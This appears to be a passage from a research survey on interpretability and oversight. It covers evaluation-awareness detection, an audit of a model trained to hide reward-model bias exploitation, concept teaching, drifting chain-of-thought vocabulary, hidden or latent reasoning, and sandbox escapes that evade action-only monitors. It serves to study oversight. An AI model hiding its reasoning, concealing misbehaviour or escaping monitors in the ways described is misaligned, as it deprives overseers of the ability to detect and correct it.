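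They first compared tests with real use. The descriptions suggested that the model was aware of being tested in 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in its output. They then steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward awareness raised the rate and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

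A verbalizer that invented its references to tests at random would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same direction. This is a serious alternative explanation for the first and last manipulations. Rewriting the chemistry question also removed its lettered answer options, and the probes described earlier confused tests with their formatting.

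The steering result is harder to explain by layout, because the two prompts behind it were matched. However, the researchers added the steering direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the result mainly shows that the verbalizer can recognise a direction associated with being tested. This makes the descriptions reasonable to use for comparing evaluations, but it does not show what the model believed in any particular transcript.

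### Success in audits

The auditing game is the defenders' best evidence because the auditor's conclusion could be marked right or wrong. The target was the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the systems that score models' answers. Later training taught it to conceal that it was exploiting most of these biases. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find a few odd habits.

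In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of the scoring system. Nothing in a recipe request would reveal that, so the result seems to pass the privileged-information test. The NLA's own training text had not included the invented study either. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text learned features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive behind them.

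The advantage was limited. Auditors rarely won without the training data, and they did not find significantly more odd habits with NLAs. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Denamganaï also cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, in which tools that only query a model from outside did better than tools that read its internals, including activation oracles.

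It is also unclear where the information in the winning descriptions came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained the target's information about the invented study. It might have added that information when given an activation about a chocolate recipe, as the verbalizer did with the invented people in the experiment by Li and colleagues. An auditor who only wants to find out what information the target contains can accept this, because the copy's information came from the target. The source matters much more for the claim that the target was thinking about the scoring system while it wrote the recipe. Researchers could check by giving the same verbalizer activations from Haiku 3.5 as it was before the misalignment training. If the descriptions still mentioned the biases, the verbalizer would be the source.

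## Coining a word for a concept and teaching it to people

A verbalizer has to describe every concept in existing English. Another approach is to coin a word for the concept and let people learn its meaning from examples and conversation, as they learn most words. Hewitt and colleagues argued that people need new words for machine concepts, but they also point out that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. A new word therefore helps only if people can find out what it means. Researchers have tried both asking the model for a definition and teaching people a concept without defining it.

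### Training one new word

In neologism learning, researchers add a token to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up when it reads the token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), using the small model Gemma 3 4B and seven simple concepts such as flattery and single-sentence answers. For each concept, a stronger model wrote three answers to each of 700 questions, following an instruction such as to flatter the user as much as possible.

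The training prompts left out that instruction and contained only the question and "Give me a ~flattery answer", where ~flattery is the new token. Gemma received the token's embedding, not its spelling, so it couldn't infer the meaning from the name. The embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, either "accurate" or "single". Training then adjusted it to make the flattering answers more likely, compared both with Gemma's usual answers and with how likely they were before training.

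The score for a word is the share of the gap it closes between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training answers,

score = (x − b) / (t − b),

where x is a measurement of Gemma's answers with the new word, b is the same measurement without it, and t is the measurement for the training answers. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, its answers with the single-sentence word averaged 1.9, and the training answers averaged 1.2, so the score is 41.0/41.7, or 98%. The seven words averaged 92%. Putting ten examples in the prompt worked much less well, with an average of 46% on five of the concepts, where the trained words scored about 100%.

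A token trained in only one sentence does not yet work as flexibly as an ordinary word. When the researchers rephrased the request, the average score for five of the concepts fell to 75%. Training with several phrasings, including negated ones such as "not ~flattery", raised the average to 96%.

### Asking the model what the word means

Researchers can also ask the model about the new word itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization. They asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and also asked it 12 open questions, such as what ~flattery responses are like. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, then condensed the 12 replies into a single instruction.

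Gemma's training on the new words included no descriptions of them, so its answers could easily have been made up. Plug-in evaluation tests this by replacing the new word in the prompt with Gemma's definition or synonym and measuring whether Gemma behaves the same way.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
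| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions did nearly as well as the words, but some of the high scores are misleading. When asked what ~flattery responses were like, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal in one reply, and playful and evasive in two others. Many of its replies also complimented the user, and Gemini's summary began with an instruction to do so. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini picked up on Gemma's writing style rather than what Gemma said about the word. The same seems to have happened with flattery, so its 100% score is poor evidence that Gemma could define its own word.

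The definition of the word for wrong answers was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. The definition scored 127% because the judge rated such replies as even more wrong than the training answers, which answered the question incorrectly. An overseer who relied on that definition would look for gibberish and miss plausible errors. Plug-in evaluation would be stricter if it compared several properties of the answers, such as their length and the kinds of mistakes in them.

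The synonyms have a different problem, which is that Gemma was probably describing, in part, the word each embedding started from. The embeddings for wrong answers and for frequent use of "like" both started from "single", and Gemma offered "small", "tiny" and "little" for the first and "solitary" and "lone" for the second. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma offered "exact" and "precise". Training the same concept from several starting words would help, because whatever stayed the same across the definitions would be more likely to come from the concept.

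### Synonyms that work only for models

The most surprising synonym, "lack", came from an informal early experiment. The researchers had trained a word for single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in its list. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers first took this for a failure. Then they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One answer, a recipe for tiramisu, was little more than a list of three ingredients and the word "Repeat".

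The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never received the new embedding. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks odd or unrelated to people but has a similar effect on models. According to the blog post, asking Gemma for a "single-sentence" answer does not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may be a better description of what the model learned than the phrase the researchers had in mind.

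The claim that the synonym is machine-only is less certain, because the researchers did not ask people to write "a lack answer", and some would probably guess that it meant something sparse. But not every odd word has this effect, since asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences. Some ordinary synonyms also failed. "Detailed" is a good synonym for the long-answer word, but asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. A word's ordinary meaning is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on a model, which is a reason for caution about any method that has a model describe itself in English.

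All of these concepts already had an English description, because the researchers used one to produce the examples. One experiment came closer to a machine concept. Its word, ~likely, stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. A person can't judge this by reading the answers. The researchers trained ~likely together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. Gemma succeeded on 67% of requests for a ~likely answer, compared with 28% when it was given five examples in the prompt instead of the trained word.

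However, 72% of the answers to requests for a ~short answer also counted as likely, so ~likely may largely mean "short". It does seem to mean something more, because when the researchers asked for an answer that was both numerical and likely, 24% were likely, compared with 10% when they asked only for a numerical one, and the answers were not short more often. But fewer of them met the standard for numbers (77%, down from 97%), which may explain the difference. The paper does not report asking Gemma to define ~likely, the most relevant test for concepts without names. The blog post acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe a word they have learned this way.

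### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero's search

People can learn a concept from examples even if nobody can define it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in AlphaZero, and Schut's team looked for ones that people lack.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with others that it had rated clearly worse. They assumed that a concept explained the preference and that it corresponded to a direction v in the network's activations. To find v, they minimised

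|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t steps into the preferred and the rejected continuation. Minimising the sum favours directions that use only a few of the d numbers in an activation. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.) If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move.

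This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The requirements for this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

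The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from human games, and found the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the first k directions in each set and calculated

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

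They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. But a positive score shows only that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, so a familiar idea might also pass if AlphaZero uses it more often than people do.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into puzzles. Each puzzle was a position that exemplified a concept, and the solution was AlphaZero's move. Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world titles, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles before attempting new ones on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described any of the concepts to them.

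| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. White can then profitably give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop, which would lose the game if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

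The results are encouraging but statistically uncertain. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, since results this spread out imply at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

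The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games, although it made that comparison for the network students. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves.

Even the individual scores are an imperfect measure of understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, which counted as a failure. In the first round, one grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move but missed an important part of the plan behind it, which counted as a success. The same player later got a puzzle on that concept wrong.

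The improvement shows that experts can come to agree with AlphaZero more often in positions of a certain kind, but not that they share its concept. A player could have learned a somewhat different idea that leads to the same moves in four puzzles. The study also didn't test whether players knew when the concept stops applying, because it applied in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues offer their own rough descriptions of the concepts, but admit that it may not be clear what the examples of a concept have in common.

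Still, teaching by example has an advantage over labelling. If staff at the online shop studied 50 messages that activated the refund model's feature, they would see the polite notes about late birthday presents that the label "angry customer" leaves out. They might then predict the model's decisions better than someone who had only the label.

### Letting the model do the teaching

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a June 2025 paper by Been Kim and colleagues, proposes that language models actively help explain themselves. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person understand the model better. In one hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero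 detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. According to the paper, one obstacle is that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. The person and the model would then have to work out the reasons together, for instance by trying hypothetical cases.

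Kim and colleagues are mainly worried about evaluation, because the pupil's replies shape what the model says next, which makes the pupil part of the method being tested. They call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Pupils differ in what they know and how they learn, models respond differently to small changes in wording, and these differences accumulate over a conversation. A researcher can rerun a probe on the same data and compare the results, but a successful lesson would be hard to repeat, and it would be hard to tell which part of it had helped.

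They mainly suggest testing whether the pupil can predict the concept's value on new examples. For the refund model, the pupil would read new messages and say which ones activate the feature. This would be a better test than the chess puzzles if it included messages where the feature is inactive. When researchers can't measure the concept directly, they can check whether the pupil gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

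Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of human pupils while developing a method, since experiments on people are slow and expensive. The result with "lack" is a reason for caution, because Gemini responded to the word much as Gemma did. A simulated pupil might therefore do well after a lesson that would teach a person nothing.

### When the teacher might mislead

A model that knows what its pupil believes can also more easily choose a false explanation that the pupil will accept. Kim and colleagues largely concede this. They say agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and methods that inspect a model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses. They add that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should use the opportunity to learn from them. That judgment was about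 the models of mid-2025 and would need to be reassessed for each new model.

Kim and colleagues' more interesting reply is that researchers could question a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control. This seems useful, but only if the researchers can interpret the evidence without the model's help, since the model can also mislead them about what the changes did. Kim and colleagues also argue that long questioning makes it harder for a model to stay consistent, but they offer no evidence for this.

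Prediction tests protect somewhat against false lessons, because a pupil who has learned something false should make bad predictions. They work less well when the lesson is mostly true, as "the refund model is lenient with angry customers" might be. Someone other than the model should therefore choose the test cases and include some where the simple explanation is likely to fail.

People need to trust the teacher less when they can check a result for themselves. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map is reversible as a whole if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant, a condition that makes the map reversible near every point. In July 2026, mathematicians used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.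 In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that checking the formula takes only a brief calculation, but that it looks like "a massive miracle" because about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish at once. He then goes through a geometric explanation that mathematicians found afterwards. The map in effect multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to produce a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why the set of allowed inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. The explanation uses concepts that already had names, and it shows why the counterexample works, but not which concepts Fable used to find it.

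## Interpreting written reasoning whose language has drifted

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues chose the new words they taught Gemma and knew what each was supposed to mean. Reasoning models can also pick up odd, unintended vocabulary during training, and then nobody knows what, if anything, the words mean. The chain of thought is the easiest part of a model's reasoning to read, so overseers lose a lot when its language drifts.

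### What the drift looks like

The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, reported that words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" recurred in its raw chains of thought. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats several such words more than ten times.

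Apollo's Bronson Schoen has read a great deal of this text. In an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he guessed, without counting, that the model's uses of these terms make sense about a third of the time. He also conceded that the uses he can follow are the ones closest to ordinary English, so the other two-thirds could include meanings he didn't recognise as well as nonsense.

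Other words changed less visibly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The model rarely used these words at first. Later it used them more, and more often to refer to something outside the task, such as whoever might be grading it. "Watcher" might at first mean a program that checks one answer, and later an unseen judge of the model's behaviour in general. Someone relying on a glossary compiled early in training would therefore misread the later text.

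The model's use of "Redwood" partly overlaps with the word's ordinary meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the evaluator METR had noted that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named it as the source of a test. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and more often than it uses "OpenAI". So the model may have meant something like "safety test" rather than being wrong about who was testing it.

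### Why a model might write this way

Pressure for brevity, a popular explanation, may well account for some terse reasoning, but it explains o3's poorly. The idea is that if developers penalise long chains of thought, a model gains by packing a phrase into a single word. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports a similar suggestion from the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who compares such shorthand to a person's notes. However, a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* asks why a model looking for efficiency would write the same word several times in a row. Schoen adds that reasoning models often copy out the whole question before they start, which suggests they are under little pressure to be brief.

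The words could instead have stable private meanings. A model might start by using an English word in a slightly unusual sense. If this helps it perform better, further training might reinforce the usage and move it further from the ordinary meaning. People could learn the resulting technical vocabulary, given enough examples.

The odd words could also be leftovers with no function. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including any words the model happened to repeat after a good piece of reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game. This explanation depends partly on chance, though, because text that made no difference would appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so training should make it less likely about as often as more likely. Schoen, commenting on 1a3orn's post,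 quotes a Meta paper on a coding model which found that gibberish usually lowers reward and fades early in training, but can increase later if some successful attempts happen to contain it.

Meaningless words can still be useful. 1a3orn suggests that filler might help a model break out of repetitive reasoning by pushing that reasoning further back in the text. In one of the o3 transcripts, a long run of repeated words ends with "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and the model then returns to the question. Jose, who has studied illegible reasoning in several models, suggests in the comments that each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, where the actual reasoning could happen. He expects that removing the words would reduce performance, though not by much.

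These explanations predict different results when a researcher edits the text and lets the model finish from there:

| Explanation | Does a definition fit? | Replace with a correct paraphrase | Replace with neutral filler | Cut the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand for brevity | Yes, a longer phrase | Answer stays the same | Answer often changes | Answer often changes |
| Private term | Yes, an unusual one | Answer stays the same | Answer often changes | Answer often changes |
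| Leftover text | No | No correct paraphrase exists | Little effect | Little effect |
| Useful filler | No | No correct paraphrase exists | Little effect | Performance falls |

To distinguish shorthand from private terms, a researcher could vary the penalty on length, since shorthand should become rarer when the penalty is lifted. Editing can't make this distinction.

A model might also use odd words to hide its reasoning from people. 1a3orn finds this implausible unless developers train against what the chain of thought contains, and word frequencies in o3's reasoning are also evidence against it. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in ordinary text when the model worked on science questions, but 6,943 times as common on alignment puzzles, where a model would have more reason to hide something. Concealment more often means steganography, in which the text looks ordinary but carries a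 hidden message. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* distinguishes that from linguistic drift, in which the text is visibly strange.

### Frequencies and contexts

Comparing word frequencies is the easiest test for drift. Researchers divide a word's rate in the chain of thought by its rate in ordinary web text and look for extreme values. If "marinade" normally appeared once in a million words, a ratio of 8,344 would mean it appeared once in about 120. Repeating the comparison at several points in training shows when the word spread. Schoen says the odd terms start at roughly their rate in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of it, and then increase enormously.

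Frequency counts find "marinade" easily but are much worse at finding "watchers", which looks normal in a sentence about being observed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a lot of text themselves to spot such terms. Frequency counts may be least likely to pick out the words that matter most to an overseer.

1a3orn also proposes checking whether the new vocabulary follows the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. In that law the word ranked r by frequency has a frequency of about

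C / (r + q)ˢ,

where C, q and s are constants fitted to the text. A poor fit would count against a new language. A good fit would prove little, because shuffling all the words of an English book leaves their frequencies unchanged and turns the book into nonsense.

Collecting uses in context is slower but more informative. Schoen and Nitishinskaya got their results for "watchers" by having a language model sort uses of the word at each stage of training by what it referred to. The model could have read too much into ambiguous cases, as with the automatic labels for features, so a person needs to check some of its decisions, reading each passage before seeing how the model sorted it.

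### Paraphrasing and cutting

Once context has suggested what a word could mean, researchers can edit the word to test whether that meaning affects the model's answer. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that the refund model writes "lantern" where a person would write "lying". A researcher replaces the word throughout one chain of thought and has the model finish 100 times from each version. It refuses the refund 80 times with the original text, 78 times with "lying", and about 40 times with "lamp", a row of dots or nothing at all. That would be good evidence that "lantern" is a private term for lying. If refusals had instead stayed at 80 with the dots and fallen to 60 with the word deleted, they would apparently depend on having something in that position rather than on the word itself.

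The repeated runs are necessary because a model can give different answers from the same text. In 2025, Schoen and his colleagues inserted or removed statements that a scenario was an alignment test. This changed how often the model misbehaved, but the rate did not go to 0% or 100%, so one edited run could easily have suggested that the statements decided everything or did nothing. That result concerns sentences in ordinary English.

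Edits can also lower performance just because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write. Jose points out that this effect is hard to separate from the loss of something useful. As a partial control, researchers could make equally unnatural edits to words that shouldn't matter.

Most of these experiments have not yet been done on o3's own vocabulary. Outside researchers can't run them freely because OpenAI has kept the model's weights private. Schoen says that Apollo has no public interpretability results on these words, and that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b doesn't have the same degraded language, so it can't serve as a substitute.

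Developers can run a related test during training by rewarding ordinary language and measuring the effect on performance. If the drift were aimless, performance should not fall. DeepSeek did this when its R1 model mixed languages in its reasoning, and Jose quotes its report of a slight loss in performance, so the mixing was apparently of some small use. But this kind of training can also make a chain of thought look more legible without making it more informative, which is why Schoen worries less about messy reasoning than about reasoning that reads beautifully. His argument is reasonable, since messy text suggests that nobody optimised it for appearances, but such text may still leave out what matters.

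### Working through "illusions"

Judging by when and where it appears, "illusions" does not look like a code for hiding misbehaviour. The word became much more common during o3's training for capabilities, before any safety training. Like the other odd terms, it appeared at a higher rate on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on alignment tasks, even after Schoen and his colleagues adjusted for the length of the reasoning. It was also far more common in some tasks than in others.

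The next step is to try a definition, and "false appearances" is an obvious candidate. It fits the phrase "illusions of passing test", which Schoen offers as an intelligible use. It fits less well in a transcript he and his interviewer read aloud, of o3 filling in a survey about what tools it would like. In one line, o3 mentions past tasks "about illusions of survey", which might mean fake surveys. In another, it mentions "prior tasks across illusions foundation", where no definition seems to work. Schoen has never seen the word mean something completely unrelated, such as "truck", but it doesn't consistently refer to hiding anything either. He finds "disclaim illusions" somewhat more coherent than "illusions" alone, so the unit of meaning may sometimes be longer than a word.

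Asking the model about the word in conversation does not help much. According to Schoen, the model denies ever having used it. OpenAI's models write their reasoning and their replies in separate channels, and he suspects they behave somewhat differently in each. A better method would be to show the model the passage, ask for a definition, and check that definition with the plug-in evaluation from the work on neologisms.

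On this evidence, "illusions" is probably a leftover that the model sometimes puts to use. Schoen similarly guesses that such words are much closer to noise than to a hidden code. I would put more weight on "watchers", which has a fairly coherent meaning that people can follow once they notice it has changed.

Better translation might not be enough, because the model's categories may also differ from ours. For example, o3 uses "training", "evaluation" and "benchmark" almost interchangeably. Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered it using the difference between its activations on prompts about evaluation and prompts about deployment, with mixed results. On some tests, steering towards either evaluation or deployment removed the model's misbehaviour. They take this as evidence that "evaluation versus deployment" is the wrong concept for this model. They instead use "metagaming" for any reasoning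 about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario, whichever setting the model believes it is in.

### Illegible text from a faulty setup

Reasoning can be illegible for reasons other than training. Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, measured how hard such text is to read. In one experiment, R1 attempted 100 GPQA questions three times each, without the answer choices, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.3, and some chains were complete gibberish.

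R1's weights are public, and many companies run copies of it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a copy run by a different company.

| | Jose's provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scored 3 or higher | 79% | 33% |
| Scored 7 or higher | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

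The remaining answers were partly correct. About 70% of the chains that scored 7 or higher in the original data led to wrong answers. On questions where the original reasoning averaged at least 7, the first copy was wrong 78% of the time and the second 48%. The obvious explanation is that the first provider set up the model badly, which damaged both the reasoning and the answers.

Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper doesn't support some of its claims with good evidence. He still thinks its other results suggest the models get some use out of illegible text. When he compared 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with correctness overall, though the more legible attempts did noticeably better or worse depending on the question. Illegible reasoning can also help a model even if a legible version would have helped more, and nostalgebraist did not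 test whether cutting the gibberish would lower accuracy.

Before interpreting strange text, researchers should check that the model is running properly, ideally by comparing its scores on a standard test across providers. This concern doesn't apply to the o3 findings, which come from OpenAI's own training runs.

### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes a token. Writing lets the model feed an intermediate result back into the first layer. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the text, unless developers change the design.

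Continuous latent reasoning is one such change. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes it as a model carrying out its chain of thought in activations, no longer limited to tokens. In the simplest version, the model's last activation becomes its next input, with no word in between. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while an activation of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 80,000 bits. The usable amount is surely far smaller, but the model could still pass on much that no single word conveys. People often call the resulting code "neuralese". When *What is neuralese?* appeared, no publicly available model was known to use it, and its theoretical benefits were largely undemonstrated.

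Recurrent depth is more limited. The model runs some of its layers several times before each token, so a 50-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers three times has an effective depth of 90. It still writes tokens and feeds them back in, but it can do more computation between them.

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail. If his figure is right, Astra is well short of neuralese, because it can take at most about twice as many dependent steps per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023,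 and long chains of reasoning still have to go through text.

OpenAI has disclosed more about the effects. Eadicicco reports that, in its documentation for Astra, OpenAI says its monitors would be less likely to catch undesirable behaviour through the chain of thought than with older models. It also says Astra can do more without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects to lose confidence in its current monitoring if this continues.

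### How much models can do without writing

Tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

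For comparison, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes nearly three doublings. The two studies used different tasks, so this is only rough evidence that Astra is ahead of the trend. Minutes of student time are also an imperfect measure of hidden reasoning, since a model might recall a trick that a student has to discover.

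In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought when pretraining had made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also helped. Ordinary progress in training therefore raises the same concern as recurrent depth. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase models' control over their chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

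An earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. This is compatible with AISI's results, since a model can gain the ability to control its reasoning without using it. AISI measured that ability by telling models to leave something out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

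### What is left for text-based methods

Methods that read text still work best on long tasks, where a model has to record plans and intermediate results. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. These methods increasingly miss shorter steps, so an overseer has to use the activations for those. Lenses and verbalizers should still be usable on a model with recurrent depth, though researchers may have to fit them separately for each pass through the repeated layers. Continuous latent reasoning could be harder for them to read. An activation that never has to become a word is less likely to keep its contents close to words, and the Jacobian lens seems to depend on that closeness.

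Even when a model can't reach its answer without writing, the text may not reveal what a monitor needs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, divide necessity into four levels and use interventions to test the lowest three. On difficult and realistic prediction tasks, monitoring failed in some cases at all three levels. Not all failures come from unfamiliar vocabulary. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, distinguish encoded reasoning and reasoning that stays inside the model from rationalisation after the fact, which can be written in ordinary English.

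Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that was given its actions but not its reasoning, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the model's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

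Developers can also pay for more readable reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

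## Checking a stated rationale against the computation

A model can explain its reasoning in ordinary words and still be wrong about what it computed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic paper, gives an example. Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

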